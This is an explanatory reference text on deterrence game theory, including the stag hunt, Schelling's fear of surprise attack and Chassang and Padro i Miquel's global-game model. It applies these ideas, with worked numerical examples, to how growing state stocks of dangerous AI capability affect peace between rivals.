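# How growing stocks of dangerous AI capability affect the stability of cooperation between states

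## Deterrence, fear of attack and strategic uncertainty

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making sure that the attacker would lose more than it could gain. Cold War strategists developed the idea for nuclear weapons, and it is being discussed again because states are acquiring artificial intelligence (AI) systems that could seriously damage a rival. As stocks of these systems grow, governments may become more careful with each other or more fearful.

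There are good reasons to expect more destructive power either to deter attacks or to encourage them. It makes war more damaging for everyone who fights, including the attacker, which should discourage attacks. But it also makes it worse to be attacked first, which gives a government that fears an attack a reason to strike first. Real weapons seem to have had both effects. *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) points out that nuclear weapons get much of the credit for the lack of direct fighting between the superpowers, while semi-automatic weapons get much of the blame for fueling Africa's civil wars.

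A state's capability stock is the amount of usable dangerous capability it holds at a given time. Cooperation means mutual restraint, in which neither state attacks or sabotages the other and both keep their agreements. Even hostile governments can cooperate in this sense. Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after suffering a first attack. A state attacks preemptively when it believes a rival is about to attack, and preventively when it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, even if the rival has no plan to strike now. Bismarck called preventive war "committing suicide from fear of death", but he also said that no government that thinks war inevitable would be foolish enough to let the enemy choose the moment (Jervis, 1978, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*).

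Dangerous AI capabilities are those that let a system do large-scale harm to another state, or help people do it. They include cyberattacks, such as breaking into the networks that run a rival's power grid or military command, and giving people the expert help they need to make biological weapons. They also include military planning, where a system picks targets or coordinates forces faster than a human staff could. Automating AI research counts as well because, although it harms nobody directly, it speeds up the growth of the other capabilities. A system that a state cannot run in quantity, or does not trust to follow orders, is less usable and so adds less to the state's stock than the system's test scores indicate.

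Major powers have not fought a war over AI, so most of the evidence is indirect. It comes from mathematical models, experiments in which people play simplified conflict games for money, simulated crises in which language models act as governments, the history of arms races and nuclear weapons, and the record of AI competition between states up to late 2026.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

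Game theory describes a conflict by listing the players, the choices open to each, and the payoff each receives from every combination of choices. A Nash equilibrium is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice, but it need not be good for any of them.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is mutual attack, although both would prefer mutual peace. Peace can hold if the two expect to meet again and again, because an attack today then forfeits the benefits of peace later. Chassang and Padro i Miquel explain that the usual case for deterrence rests on this logic: peace holds if the quick gain from a surprise attack is smaller than the long-run cost of the conflict it starts, and weapons raise that cost.

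The stag hunt comes from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they catch a stag, but if one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers his share of the stag to a rabbit, but he will chase the rabbit if he thinks the others are about to. Jervis found nearly the same ranking of outcomes in a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain alone built, it would gain an advantage. If both Britain and Russia built, they would spend a good deal of money and end up where they started. If Russia alone built, Britain would be much worse off. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning the possibility that neither side would build.

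The table below shows a stag hunt between two states, A and B. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second. A payoff of 10 represents the full value of lasting peace.

| | B stays peaceful | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays peaceful** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
| **A attacks** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Mutual peace is an equilibrium, since a state that attacks a peaceful rival drops from 10 to 8. Mutual attack is an equilibrium too, since a state that holds back while its rival attacks drops from 4 to 0. What a state should do therefore depends on what it expects. Let *q* be the chance, in A's estimation, that B will attack. Then

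- staying peaceful brings A 10(1 − *q*) on average;
- attacking brings A 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*.

The two expected payoffs are equal when *q* is one third. If A estimates *q* at 40%, it can expect 6 from staying peaceful and 6.4 from attacking, so it attacks, even though it wants nothing B has and would have preferred peace.

A state does better to attack if it thinks the chance that the other will attack is more than one third. Because this threshold is below one half, game theorists call war the risk-dominant equilibrium. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the losses each state would suffer by deviating from it alone. Each state would lose 2 by deviating from peace, for a product of 4, and 4 by deviating from war, for a product of 16. War is therefore the safer choice for a state that is unsure what the other will do, even though both are better off at peace.

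The same two losses correspond to two motives for war. The predatory incentive is what a state gains by attacking a rival that would have stayed peaceful, which is 8 − 10, or −2. The preemptive incentive is what it gains by attacking, rather than staying peaceful, when the rival attacks, which is 4 − 0, or 4. If both capability stocks grow, the effect on the tolerable level of doubt depends on the weapon. If the only change is that a surprise attack brings the attacker less, say 6 instead of 8, the tolerable level rises from one third to one half. If the only change is that the victim suffers more, say −4 instead of 0, it falls from one third to one fifth. If both changes happen together, it stays at one third, and the extra destructive power makes peace neither more nor less stable.

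Second-strike capability raises the payoff of the state that is attacked first. If that state can hit back as hard after a surprise attack as in a war that both sides start together, being attacked first leaves it no worse off than in such a war. Its payoff in the table rises from 0 to 4, the preemptive incentive vanishes, and no amount of suspicion makes attacking the better choice. For Jervis, this explains why nuclear weapons can be stabilising even though nobody can defend against them, because both sides can have a second-strike capability at once and neither would gain by striking first in a crisis. But having nuclear weapons does not guarantee a second-strike capability. *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, a Cold War analysis from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, argued that Western journalists had greatly overestimated the difficulties of a Soviet surprise attack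 and vastly underestimated the complexity of retaliation.

### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

The economist Thomas Schelling was the first to ask formally whether fear alone can start a war. *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), written for RAND, became a chapter of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition). The chapter opens with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. It seems that a small temptation to shoot on each side could grow through these expectations until somebody fires.

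Schelling first found that fear of attack does not build on itself between rational players. He gave each side a fixed chance of attacking when it should not, through irrationality, accident or a misjudged payoff, and assumed that both sides knew both chances. With his numbers (1 for peace, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for the victim, 0 if both attack), both sides still do best to hold back when each chance is 20%. Once either chance passes 50%, both attack. There is no gradual build-up between these outcomes, and the higher layers of "he thinks that I think" add nothing to the first. The tipping point depends on how the loss from wrongly attacking compares with the loss from wrongly waiting, the same rule that gives one third in the table above.

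The spiral appears when fear changes the likelihood of an attack rather than the decision to make one. This can happen between nervous people with guns, but also between calm governments with imperfect warning systems. An operator may mistake an attacking plane for a seagull, or the reverse, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A government that grows more worried about surprise attack will usually accept more false alarms, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. This gives its rival cause for worry, and the rival adjusts its own system in the same way. Both end up in more danger than if they had left their systems alone.

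Schelling recognized that a way out would be hard to negotiate, because the important rules are how long each side waits and how sure it must be before acting, and inspectors cannot see those rules. He thought that states might do better to visibly weaken their own ability to launch a surprise attack, or even to pay for improvements to a rival's warning system. But better equipment does not always help, since some improvements lead both sides to settle on a higher rate of false alarms.

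### The security dilemma

In Schelling's chapter the danger comes from accidents and alarms. Jervis added that it can also come from sensible precautions. His security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer leaves other states less safe. A householder who puts bars on the windows threatens nobody, but the navy Britain needed to keep its shipping lanes open inevitably threatened every other state with a coast, overseas trade or colonies.

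Jervis argues that the sharpness of the dilemma depends above all on how badly a state fares when it is exploited, the 0 in the table. A state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other does, whereas a more vulnerable state is under pressure to react to the first ambiguous sign. The dilemma also depends on whether weapons make attacking easier than defending, and on whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. If they do, a peaceful state can arm without alarming its neighbours. What states believe about these conditions matters as much as the facts. In 1914 the general staffs rushed to attack because they expected the side that moved first to win quickly. Trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong, but the war had already begun.

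States can also start wars because they expect a rival to back down, and measures that reduce fear of attack can make this more likely. If a state gains more from exploiting a peaceful rival than from peace, and mutual war is the worst outcome of all, the game is Chicken rather than a stag hunt, and each side tries to convince the other that it will not back down. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) derives both games from a dispute over territory and finds that making war more damaging can make conflict more likely, because a state that knows its rival will concede a lot to avoid disaster has more reason to seize territory. The paper interprets much of the Cold War as aggression from a lack of fear. Its result assumes that a state that does not challenge its rival never risks a conflict. The paper notes that if surprise attacks could start a war automatically,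 the combination of very damaging conflict and a large first-mover advantage could bring back the stag hunt.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about the other side

Governments can be uncertain about facts, such as how many missiles a rival has, whether an AI system really works, or what the rival would gain from a war. Strategic uncertainty is doubt about what the other side will do, and it arises because the two sides assess the situation differently. *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2007) separates the two in its list of explanations of war. One explanation is that states cannot signal their strength or prefer to hide it. Another is spirals of events and arms races, for which the paper cites Schelling and Jervis. Inspections can settle questions of fact, but they help less when each side knows the other's arsenal well enough and is still unsure how the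 other sees the situation.

Complete information, in which both sides know all the payoffs and know that they know them, rules out strategic uncertainty in this sense. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved that even a tiny departure from complete information can make a large difference in games with two players and two choices each. In a global game, each player sees the true payoffs with a small private error. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players' reasoning about each other leads them to the risk-dominant equilibrium, even where complete information would leave two equilibria to choose from.

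Suppose the value of peace varies and each state has only an imprecise reading of it. If its reading is low enough, a state will attack whatever it expects its rival to do. A state with a slightly better reading knows that its rival's may be worse and that the rival may therefore attack, so it attacks too. The same reasoning applies to the next better reading, and so on, until peace is worth choosing even if the rival is as likely to attack as not. In the table, those odds give a peaceful state an average of 5 and an attacking state an average of 6, so peace worth 10 is not enough, and it would have to be worth more than 12.

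People in laboratory experiments do not follow the theorem strictly. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) pooled eight earlier stag hunt experiments with 970 subjects and added a new one. Subjects chose the cooperative action more often when it was risk-dominant, but risk dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for a majority to choose it. In the pooled treatments where cooperation was no safer a bet than the alternative, the share of subjects cooperating by the eighth round ranged from zero to 90%. The amount of doubt that cooperation could survive, one third in the table, predicted behaviour better than risk dominance did, and people cooperated more when it was larger. The one-third figure is therefore better read as a measure of how fragile the peace is than as a forecast of war.

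## The model in which more weapons can make peace harder to keep

In the stag hunt above, lasting peace was worth 10 by assumption, and extra weapons could help or hurt depending on which of the other payoffs they changed. Chassang and Padro i Miquel place that game inside a longer one, in which two sides repeatedly choose between peace and attack. The value of lasting peace therefore comes from the periods in which peace holds, and all the payoffs of war depend on how many weapons the sides own. They then work out what happens to peace when both arsenals grow together.

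The working paper dates from April 2008, and Chassang and Padro i Miquel published the article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in November 2010. The published abstract makes the same claims as the working paper's, with slight changes in wording, such as "asymmetry" in military strength instead of "inequality". The formulas below follow the working paper.

### The choice in each period

The paper describes two neighbouring groups, which could be countries or armed factions within one country. In a separate paper on defensive weapons, Chassang and Padro i Miquel use the same game for two countries. In each period, both sides choose simultaneously whether to attack or stay peaceful. If both stay peaceful, each receives π, the benefit of one period of peace, and the game continues. If either attacks, the game ends and each side receives a single payoff covering everything the conflict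 brings it, however long the fighting lasts.

| | Rival stays peaceful | Rival attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay peaceful** | π, and the game continues | *S* |
| **Attack** | *F* | *W* |

*F* is the payoff to the side that strikes first, *W* is each side's payoff when both attack at once, and *S* is the payoff to the victim of a surprise attack, who can only strike second. The model assumes *F* > *W* > *S*, so if war comes, a side does best by striking first and worst by being surprised.

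In this section, both sides have the same stock of weapons, *k*, although the paper also treats unequal stocks. A side does better in war if it has more weapons and worse if its rival has more. If both stocks grow by the same amount, war becomes more painful for both sides, so *F*, *W* and *S* all fall.

The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much the future counts. With δ = 0.9, a benefit of 100 in the next period is worth 90 now. Permanent peace is worth π + δπ + δ²π + …, which adds up to π/(1 − δ), or 10π when δ = 0.9.

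Because *W* is larger than *S*, a side that expects an attack does better to attack as well. Mutual attack is therefore an equilibrium at every level of armament. Peace can also be an equilibrium, depending on π. The cooperation threshold is the smallest π at which peace can last, so peace is more fragile when the threshold is higher.

### The threshold when both sides know the payoffs

Under complete information, a side that trusts its rival to stay peaceful can have π/(1 − δ) by staying peaceful itself, or *F* by attacking. Peace can last if the first is at least as large as the second, which makes the threshold

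(1 − δ)*F*.

Putting off the attack does not change the condition, because the side would face the same comparison in every later period.

*W* and *S* do not appear in this formula because, in a peaceful equilibrium, each side is certain that the other will not attack, so neither needs to consider what it would suffer as a victim. Only the predatory incentive, *F* − π/(1 − δ), can break the peace.

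### The threshold when each side has its own reading

Chassang and Padro i Miquel introduce strategic uncertainty by letting the value of peace vary from period to period. Each side gets a reading of the current value with a small private error and learns the true value only afterwards. Occasionally, peace is worth so little that attacking is the best choice whatever the rival does. However rare these periods are, they set off the chain of reasoning described earlier. In the most peaceful equilibrium that remains, each side stays peaceful if its reading is at or above a cutoff and attacks if it is below.

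A side whose reading falls exactly on the cutoff knows that its rival's reading is probably a little different, and it has no reason to think it higher rather than lower. It must therefore put the chance of an attack at one half. Peace is worth choosing at those odds if

½ × π/(1 − δ) + ½ × *S* ≥ ½ × *F* + ½ × *W*.

The left side is the average payoff from staying peaceful and the right side the average payoff from attacking. Doubling everything and moving *S* across gives π/(1 − δ) ≥ *F* + *W* − *S*, so the threshold is

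(1 − δ)(*F* + *W* − *S*).

For the stag hunt in the previous section, where *F* = 8, *W* = 4 and *S* = 0, the formula gives 12, the same value that lasting peace had to have there.

This calculation does not depend on the size of the errors. If readings become a thousand times more precise, the rival's reading will be a thousand times closer to one's own, but a side whose reading is at the cutoff still cannot tell whether the rival's is just above or just below it, so the odds stay at one half. *S* therefore matters even when the errors are extremely small. Surprise attacks on a peaceful rival almost never happen in the model when errors are that small, but the possibility of one still determines where the cutoff lies.

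In the last step of the argument, the value of peace is almost always very close to a fixed value, π. If π is above the threshold, readings almost never fall below the cutoff and peace can last. If π is below it, war breaks out at once, even though the situation now looks almost identical to one of complete information.

The second threshold exceeds the first by (1 − δ)(*W* − *S*), where *W* − *S* is the preemptive incentive. Because *W* is always larger than *S*, peace is always harder to keep under strategic uncertainty. According to the paper, it makes little difference whether the two sides are unsure about the value of peace or about the gain from a surprise attack.

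The method comes from *Fear of Miscoordination and the Robustness of Cooperation in Dynamic Global Games* (Chassang, 2010), which studies a wider class of games in which cooperation can end for good. In those games too, whether cooperation can last depends partly on what players receive when one cooperates and the other does not. Unlike the single-round games that van Damme and Carlsson studied, these games keep more than one equilibrium however precise the information becomes. In the weapons model, this is because a side that is sure of being attacked does better to attack, however valuable peace is, so no reading is good enough to make peace the right choice regardless of what the rival does. A π above the threshold therefore makes peace possible but does not guarantee it.

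A state may not be able to overcome these problems by building a record of restraint. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) finds that in games that can end permanently, a reputation can be useless even to a patient player whose every action the others can see, although the paper also identifies conditions under which reputation keeps its full value. Applied to repeated global games, its results give a separate reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome.

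### What additional weapons do to the two thresholds

Under complete information, more weapons always make peace easier to keep. When both stocks grow, the attacker gains less from a surprise attack, *F* falls, and the threshold falls with it.

Under strategic uncertainty, the threshold depends on *F* + *W* − *S*. Growing stocks reduce all three payoffs, but because *S*, the victim's payoff, is subtracted, a lower *S* raises the threshold. More weapons therefore help only if *F* and *W* together fall by more than *S*. If *S* falls by more, the growing fear of waiting outweighs the shrinking temptation to attack.

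To see when this happens, the paper specifies where the payoffs come from. The two sides fight over a prize worth *m*, and each side's chance of winning it equals its share of all the weapons in the fight. Each side also suffers damage *D*, which depends on the other's weapons and occurs whether it wins or loses. Surprise changes how much the weapons count. The stock of the side that strikes first counts as ρF times its real size, where ρF is greater than 1, and the victim's stock counts as ρS times its real size, where ρS is less than 1. With equal stocks,

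- *F* = *m* × ρF/(ρF + ρS) − *D*(ρS*k*)
- *W* = *m*/2 − *D*(*k*)
- *S* = *m* × ρS/(ρF + ρS) − *D*(ρF*k*)

The three damage terms explain most of the results below. If one side attacks first, it faces a weakened version of the victim's arsenal, while the victim faces a strengthened version of the attacker's. If both attack at the same time, each faces the other's arsenal at its actual strength.

### A worked example

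The following numbers are this reference's own illustration and do not appear in the paper. The prize *m* is 100, the multipliers are ρF = 1.5 and ρS = 0.5, and δ is 0.9. Damage is *D*(*k*) = 200*k*⁴/(*k*⁴ + 10⁴). This curve is almost flat for small stocks, rises steeply, passes 100 at a stock of 10 and levels off towards 200, twice the value of the prize. The payoffs become

- *F* = 75 − *D*(0.5*k*)
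- *W* = 50 − *D*(*k*)
- *S* = 25 − *D*(1.5*k*)

Suppose each side has a stock of 7. An attacker faces the equivalent of 3.5 weapons and suffers damage of 3.0, so *F* is 72.0. In a war that both start, each suffers 38.7, so *W* is 11.3. A victim faces the equivalent of 10.5 weapons and suffers 109.7, so *S* is −84.7. The threshold under complete information is 0.1 × 72.0, or 7.2. Under strategic uncertainty it is 0.1 × (72.0 + 11.3 + 84.7), or 16.8.

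The table repeats the calculation for other stocks. Its last column shows the highest chance of a rival attack at which staying peaceful is still the better choice, assuming peace is worth 12 per period, or 120 in total if it lasts.

| Stock *k* | *F* | *W* | *S* | Threshold, complete information | Threshold, strategic uncertainty | Tolerable chance of attack if π = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
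| close to 0 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 | 7.5 | 10.0 | 64% |
| 5 | 74.2 | 38.2 | −23.1 | 7.4 | 13.6 | 43% |
| 7 | 72.0 | 11.3 | −84.7 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 33% |
| 10 | 63.2 | −50.0 | −142.0 | 6.3 | 15.5 | 38% |
| 20 | −25.0 | −138.2 | −172.6 | −2.5 | 0.9 | 81% |

Under complete information, the threshold falls with each increase in the stock. At a stock of 20 it is negative, so each side would accept losing up to 2.5 per period rather than start a war. A peace worth 12 is safe at every stock.

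Under strategic uncertainty, the threshold rises to a peak of about 17.2 when each side has a stock of about 7.9, then falls. A peace worth 12 survives when stocks are below about 4.2, fails when they are between about 4.2 and 12.3, and survives again above that. Two sides could therefore be at peace with few weapons, at war with a moderate number, and at peace again with many, without either side becoming greedier.

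This happens because a victim reaches the steep part of the damage curve at smaller stocks than an attacker does. The curve is steepest at about 8.8 effective weapons. A victim faces that many when each side has a stock of 5.9, two sides that attack each other at the same time face them at 8.8, and a lone attacker faces them only at 17.6. Between stocks of 5 and 7, the victim's payoff falls by 62, while the payoff from mutual attack, *W*, falls by 27 and the lone attacker's payoff, *F*, falls by only 2. The preemptive incentive therefore grows much faster than the predatory incentive shrinks. Between 10 and 20, the victim is already close to the worst outcome and loses only another 31, while *F* and *W* fall by 88 each, so additional weapons mostly hurt whoever attacks.

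The last column shows the same result as a measure of how fragile peace is. At a stock of 7, a side that attacks a peaceful rival gives up 48, and a side that waits for an attack loses 96, so peace is the better choice only if the chance of attack is below one third, as in the stag hunt. Since people in laboratory experiments do not strictly follow the global-game cutoff, the fall in this threshold from 64% to 33% and its rise to 81% are probably a better guide to how real governments behave than the exact stocks at which peace fails.

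### Guns and nuclear weapons

Chassang and Padro i Miquel use this shape to explain the different records of nuclear weapons and semi-automatic weapons. They place nuclear weapons at the far end of the curve and semi-automatic weapons in the middle.

The paper assumes that the gap between *W* and *S* is smallest when stocks are very large. This is the idea of mutually assured destruction, in which a war would destroy both sides completely whoever began it, so neither gains by striking first, whether from greed or from fear. The paper proves that under this assumption the threshold is lowest when stocks grow without limit.

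The example for the middle range is a society that replaces its traditional weapons with machine guns. The kind of weapon changes along with the number, so a further increase in the stock adds much more damage than before. The paper proves its result for an extreme case, where the damage curve is vertical at some stock *k*\*. The threshold must then be rising when each side has about *k*\*/ρF weapons, because a victim would face exactly *k*\*. Chassang and Padro i Miquel call technologies of this kind disruptive and point out that a steep S-shaped curve is enough for the result.

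The explanation is plausible, but the paper does not test it. The paper has no data on civil wars or Cold War crises, and it does not estimate where rifles or warheads lie on the curve. Civil wars in Africa and the rivalry between the superpowers also differed in many ways besides the weapons. In the model, a nuclear arsenal that is small, or that a surprise attack could mostly destroy, might well lie on the steep part of the curve rather than at the safe end.

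The same reasoning changes the case for outside peacekeepers. Under complete information, expecting peacekeepers to arrive only after fighting has begun makes peace harder to keep, because their arrival would shorten the punishment for attacking. The best policy would be a firm promise never to intervene. Under strategic uncertainty, peacekeepers also reduce the need to strike first, because they shorten the victim's suffering. This second effect is stronger in wars where the victim would otherwise keep falling further behind, and even late help can support peace in those wars. If the victim can recover and hit back, help supports peace only if it comes early enough.

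### What the result depends on

The threshold rises and falls because of particular assumptions about weapons, and changing the numbers in the example shows how much each assumption matters.

Damage has to have a ceiling. Chassang and Padro i Miquel justify this by saying that after a complete nuclear holocaust the number of bombs used makes no difference. If damage instead kept growing with the square of the stock, large stocks would be the most dangerous. In the example, *F* + *W* − *S* would grow without limit, because each increase in the stock would add more damage to the victim than to an attacker and a side in a simultaneous war combined.

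The result also depends on the damage curve having a steep stretch in the middle. The curve *D*(*k*) = 200*k*/(*k* + 10) has the same ceiling and also passes 100 at a stock of 10, but each weapon adds less damage than the one before. With the same multipliers, the threshold under strategic uncertainty falls from 10 with hardly any weapons to 7.9 at a stock of 5, 5.3 at 10 and 1.7 at 20. More weapons therefore make peace easier to keep throughout, just as they do under complete information.

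The dangerous middle also requires a large enough first-strike advantage. If surprise raises the attacker's effective strength by only 10% and lowers the victim's by 10%, the threshold under the original damage curve falls from 6.0 with hardly any weapons to 5.7 at a stock of 5, 4.6 at 7 and about zero at 10, and the dangerous middle disappears. In *Causes of War*, a survey of formal theories, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) also treat a first-strike advantage as a requirement for preemptive war, but they add that a perceived advantage is enough. If governments wrongly believe that surprise would be decisive, they may therefore be in the dangerous middle even if their weapons don't give that advantage.

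The safety of very large arsenals depends on how much of the victim's strength survives an attack. In the example, a surprise attack halves the victim's effective strength whatever its stock, so a large enough arsenal always leaves enough to retaliate with. If the attack instead disarmed the victim completely, so that ρS was zero, the attacker would take the whole prize and suffer nothing. As stocks grew, the threshold under strategic uncertainty would rise from 15 to almost 23 and then fall back to 15, so a peace worth 12 would fail at every level of armament. Under complete information the threshold would be 10 at every stock, so adding weapons would not deter an attack.

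### Stocks that states choose

In the model, the stocks of weapons are fixed and cost nothing, and states do not choose them. Chassang and Padro i Miquel describe the choice of stocks as an obvious subject for further work.

When states choose their own arms levels, they may be unable to stay at the peaceful low end of the curve. Baliga and Sjöström discuss a game in which each side picks either a cheap, low level of arms or an expensive, high one. If both sides would be safe at the low level, neither needs to pay for more to defend itself. But the best response to a lightly armed rival may be to arm heavily and attack, in which case the game has no peaceful equilibrium.

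Arms also use up resources that would otherwise make peace worth more. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* builds a model around this effect. A state that arms to deter its rival gets less out of the status quo, which makes the rival less secure and leads to further arming. In terms of the thresholds, π falls as *k* rises. A lower threshold under complete information then no longer proves that more weapons make peace safer, because the peace they protect is worth less.

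Growing stocks can lead to war even when the current stocks would be safe if they stayed the same. Suppose that in the example each side has a stock of 4, where a peace worth 12 is just safe, but both know that their stocks will reach 5 in the next period and expect to fight then. One more period of peace followed by war is worth 12 + 0.9 × 38.2, or about 46, while a surprise attack now is worth about 75, so each side would attack at once. The model is best suited to arsenals that change slowly, and should be applied with care to capabilities that grow quickly, including AI.

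### Other kinds of doubt and other ways out

How worrying this result is also depends on the kind of doubt governments have. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky 2023) studies a single-round game in which each side thinks the other may be a "bad type" that always attacks. A peaceful equilibrium exists as long as neither side puts that chance above a certain limit. The limit falls as the gain from striking first or the loss from striking second grows, so the victim's payoff matters here too. In the stag hunt above, the limit is one third, so a 5% suspicion would leave peace possible, whereas in the global game even the tiniest private error rules it out. Real governments have both kinds of doubt.

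The assumption that both sides move at once also makes peace harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky consider a version in which one side moves first and the other reacts to what it sees. The second side always answers an attack with a counterattack, so the first side gains nothing from surprise. If the second side never misreads a peaceful move, the first side can tolerate a 60% chance that its rival is a bad type in the stag hunt, up from one third when both move at once. Misreadings lower this figure, and moving in turn stops helping once the second side mistakes 40% of peaceful moves for attacks. Good warning systems can therefore support peace if states have time to respond to what they show.

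Chassang and Padro i Miquel also leave out bargaining. In a related game where each side has private information about its own cost of attacking, Baliga and Sjöström show that a binding treaty to share the disputed resource equally would solve the problem. Both sides would sign, because every type of government in that game prefers mutual peace to mutual war. States have nobody to enforce such a treaty, and talk without enforcement does not always help. The survey describes cases in which friendly messages create enough trust for peace, but it also cites Acharya and Ramsay's 2013 negative results for talk in a global game.

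Baliga and Sjöström's earlier paper on territorial disputes also finds that as war becomes more destructive, the probability of conflict can rise over some ranges and fall over others. Their game resembles a stag hunt only if conflict does fairly little damage and the first-mover advantage is large, and otherwise it is closer to Chicken. Both models therefore imply that more destructive weapons can endanger peace, but they point to different remedies. Making a surprise attack less harmful to its victim reduces the fear that leads states to attack in a stag hunt, but in Chicken it also reduces the fear that partly deters the challenger.

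## Unequal arsenals, defences and hidden programmes in theory

In the worked example, both sides own the same number of weapons and each knows what the other owns. Real rivals are rarely so evenly matched and often hide what they have, so a growing stock can affect peace differently.

### When one side is stronger

Chassang and Padro i Miquel hold the weaker side's stock fixed and let the stronger side's grow. Under complete information, this always makes peace harder to keep, because the threshold for peace depends on whichever side gains more from a surprise attack, and the stronger side's gain rises with its lead.

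Under strategic uncertainty, the fears of both sides count as well. Let Π be the total value of lasting peace, π/(1 − δ). If neither side would gain by attacking a peaceful rival, peace can last when

(Π − *F*₁)(Π − *F*₂) > (*W*₁ − *S*₁)(*W*₂ − *S*₂).

This is the risk-dominance test from the stag hunt, with separate payoffs for sides 1 and 2 and their preemptive incentives on the right. The table applies it to the running example, with the weaker side's stock at 7.

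| Stronger side's stock | Threshold, complete information | Threshold, strategic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7.2 | 16.8 |
| 14 | 8.3 | 12.9 |
| 21 | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| without limit | 9.7 | 9.7 |

A peace worth 12 per period fails between equals and at two to one, but holds at three to one. The weaker side's preemptive incentive explains most of this. Against an overwhelming rival, the weaker side loses everything whether it is caught by surprise or attacks at the same moment, so it has nothing to gain by attacking first. The stronger side would be 71 worse off in a surprise attack than in a simultaneous one, but it has no reason to expect a surprise attack, so the formula multiplies that 71 by zero. Only the predatory incentive remains, which is why the two thresholds meet at 9.7.

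The stronger side's extra weapons also raise the total, so the table mixes the effect of inequality with that of a larger total. With the total fixed at 14 weapons, the threshold is 16.8 if each side has 7 and 12.2 if one has 10.5 and the other 3.5, so inequality by itself helps in this example. Chassang and Padro i Miquel conclude that policies meant to level the playing field may be misguided, but the example suggests that this depends on how many weapons each side has at parity. Parity is dangerous at stocks where the damage curve is steep, and safe at larger ones. If a side with 2 weapons catches up with a rival that has 7, the threshold rises from 11.9 to 16.8, but if a side with 7 catches up with a rival that has 21, it falls from 10.1 to about zero.

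The weaker side must still keep some arms, because nothing else restrains an overwhelmingly strong rival from attacking out of greed. The stronger side's gain from a surprise attack is the whole prize minus the damage that the surviving half of the weaker arsenal can do. This gain is 100 if the weaker side has disarmed, 97 if it has 7 weapons, 61 if it has 14, and zero if it has 20. A peace worth 80 in total would therefore protect a side with 14 weapons but not one with 7. The paper recommends restrained superiority, not a monopoly of force.

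Unequal arsenals help keep the peace only where fear is what threatens it. Jackson and Morelli study countries that choose their arms, see each other's choices and then decide in turn whether to attack, so none of them fears a surprise. In that model, wars break out between countries with different levels of arms. Unless the losses from war are very small or ruinous, no level of arms keeps the peace for good. Two countries at peace with matching arsenals would each be tempted to cut theirs slightly, since attacking a slightly weaker country still isn't worthwhile. The countries end up varying their arms unpredictably, and eventually a heavily armed one faces a lightly armed one and attacks.

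Parity has another cost if wars can escalate by accident. Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models a conventional war between nuclear powers in which each extra day brings some risk of an unintended nuclear exchange. Evenly matched armies take longer to defeat each other. If the defender would win with probability *p*, the chance that the war turns nuclear is

*n* / (*n* + α/(*p*(1 − *p*))),

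where *n* measures how accident-prone the nuclear forces are and α how quickly conventional wars end. With *n* and α equal, the chance is 20% when *p* is one half and 8% when *p* is 90%. A weak defender that adds conventional forces at first makes nuclear escalation more likely, and makes it less likely once it has passed parity. Only the defender can arm in the model, so it does not show what happens if the challenger responds.

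A state's rise towards superiority can also be dangerous. In Baliga and Sjöström's territorial model, a rising power becomes more willing to challenge the status quo as it gains strength, while the established power becomes less willing. If the established power starts out much stronger, or holds territory in proportion to its strength, a small gain by the rising power increases the risk of conflict. Once the rising power is strong enough, the established power's growing caution has the larger effect and the risk falls.

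### Shields, allies and peacekeepers

Missile shields and bunkers are not used to attack, so they might seem to reduce fear without adding to greed. The American government defended its 2002 missile defence programme in much this way, while Russia and China called it destabilising. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) examines what happens when one of two otherwise equal countries acquires a shield.

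Under complete information, the shield makes peace harder to keep. Fear of retaliation had kept its owner peaceful, and the shield protects the owner against that retaliation without increasing its gain from the first strike.

Under strategic uncertainty, the shield also reassures its owner, who has less reason to strike first. Whether this is enough to make peace more stable depends on when the shield is useful. Protection against a surprise attack reduces the owner's fear only in the first period of a war, while protection against retaliation counts in every later period. A shield is therefore less likely to stabilise peace the more governments care about the future. Suppose that the shield is worth 1 per period to its owner in open war, that it reduces the rival's gain from striking first by 1, and that before it had the shield, the owner would have been 10 worse off in a surprise attack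 than in a simultaneous one. With a discount factor of 0.9, the shield helps peace only if it is worth more than 9.9 to its owner in the period of a surprise attack. With a discount factor of 0.5, that threshold falls to 1.1.

Unlike a shield, an ally can make its help depend on who started the war. A third country might promise to fight for one side only if that side suffers an unprovoked attack. The promise raises that side's payoff if it is the victim but not if it is the aggressor. In the model, such a promise always makes peace easier to keep under strategic uncertainty, and it leaves the threshold unchanged under complete information. But the ally must be able to tell who attacked first. Otherwise it ends up helping its partner in every war, and the alliance has the same effect as a shield.

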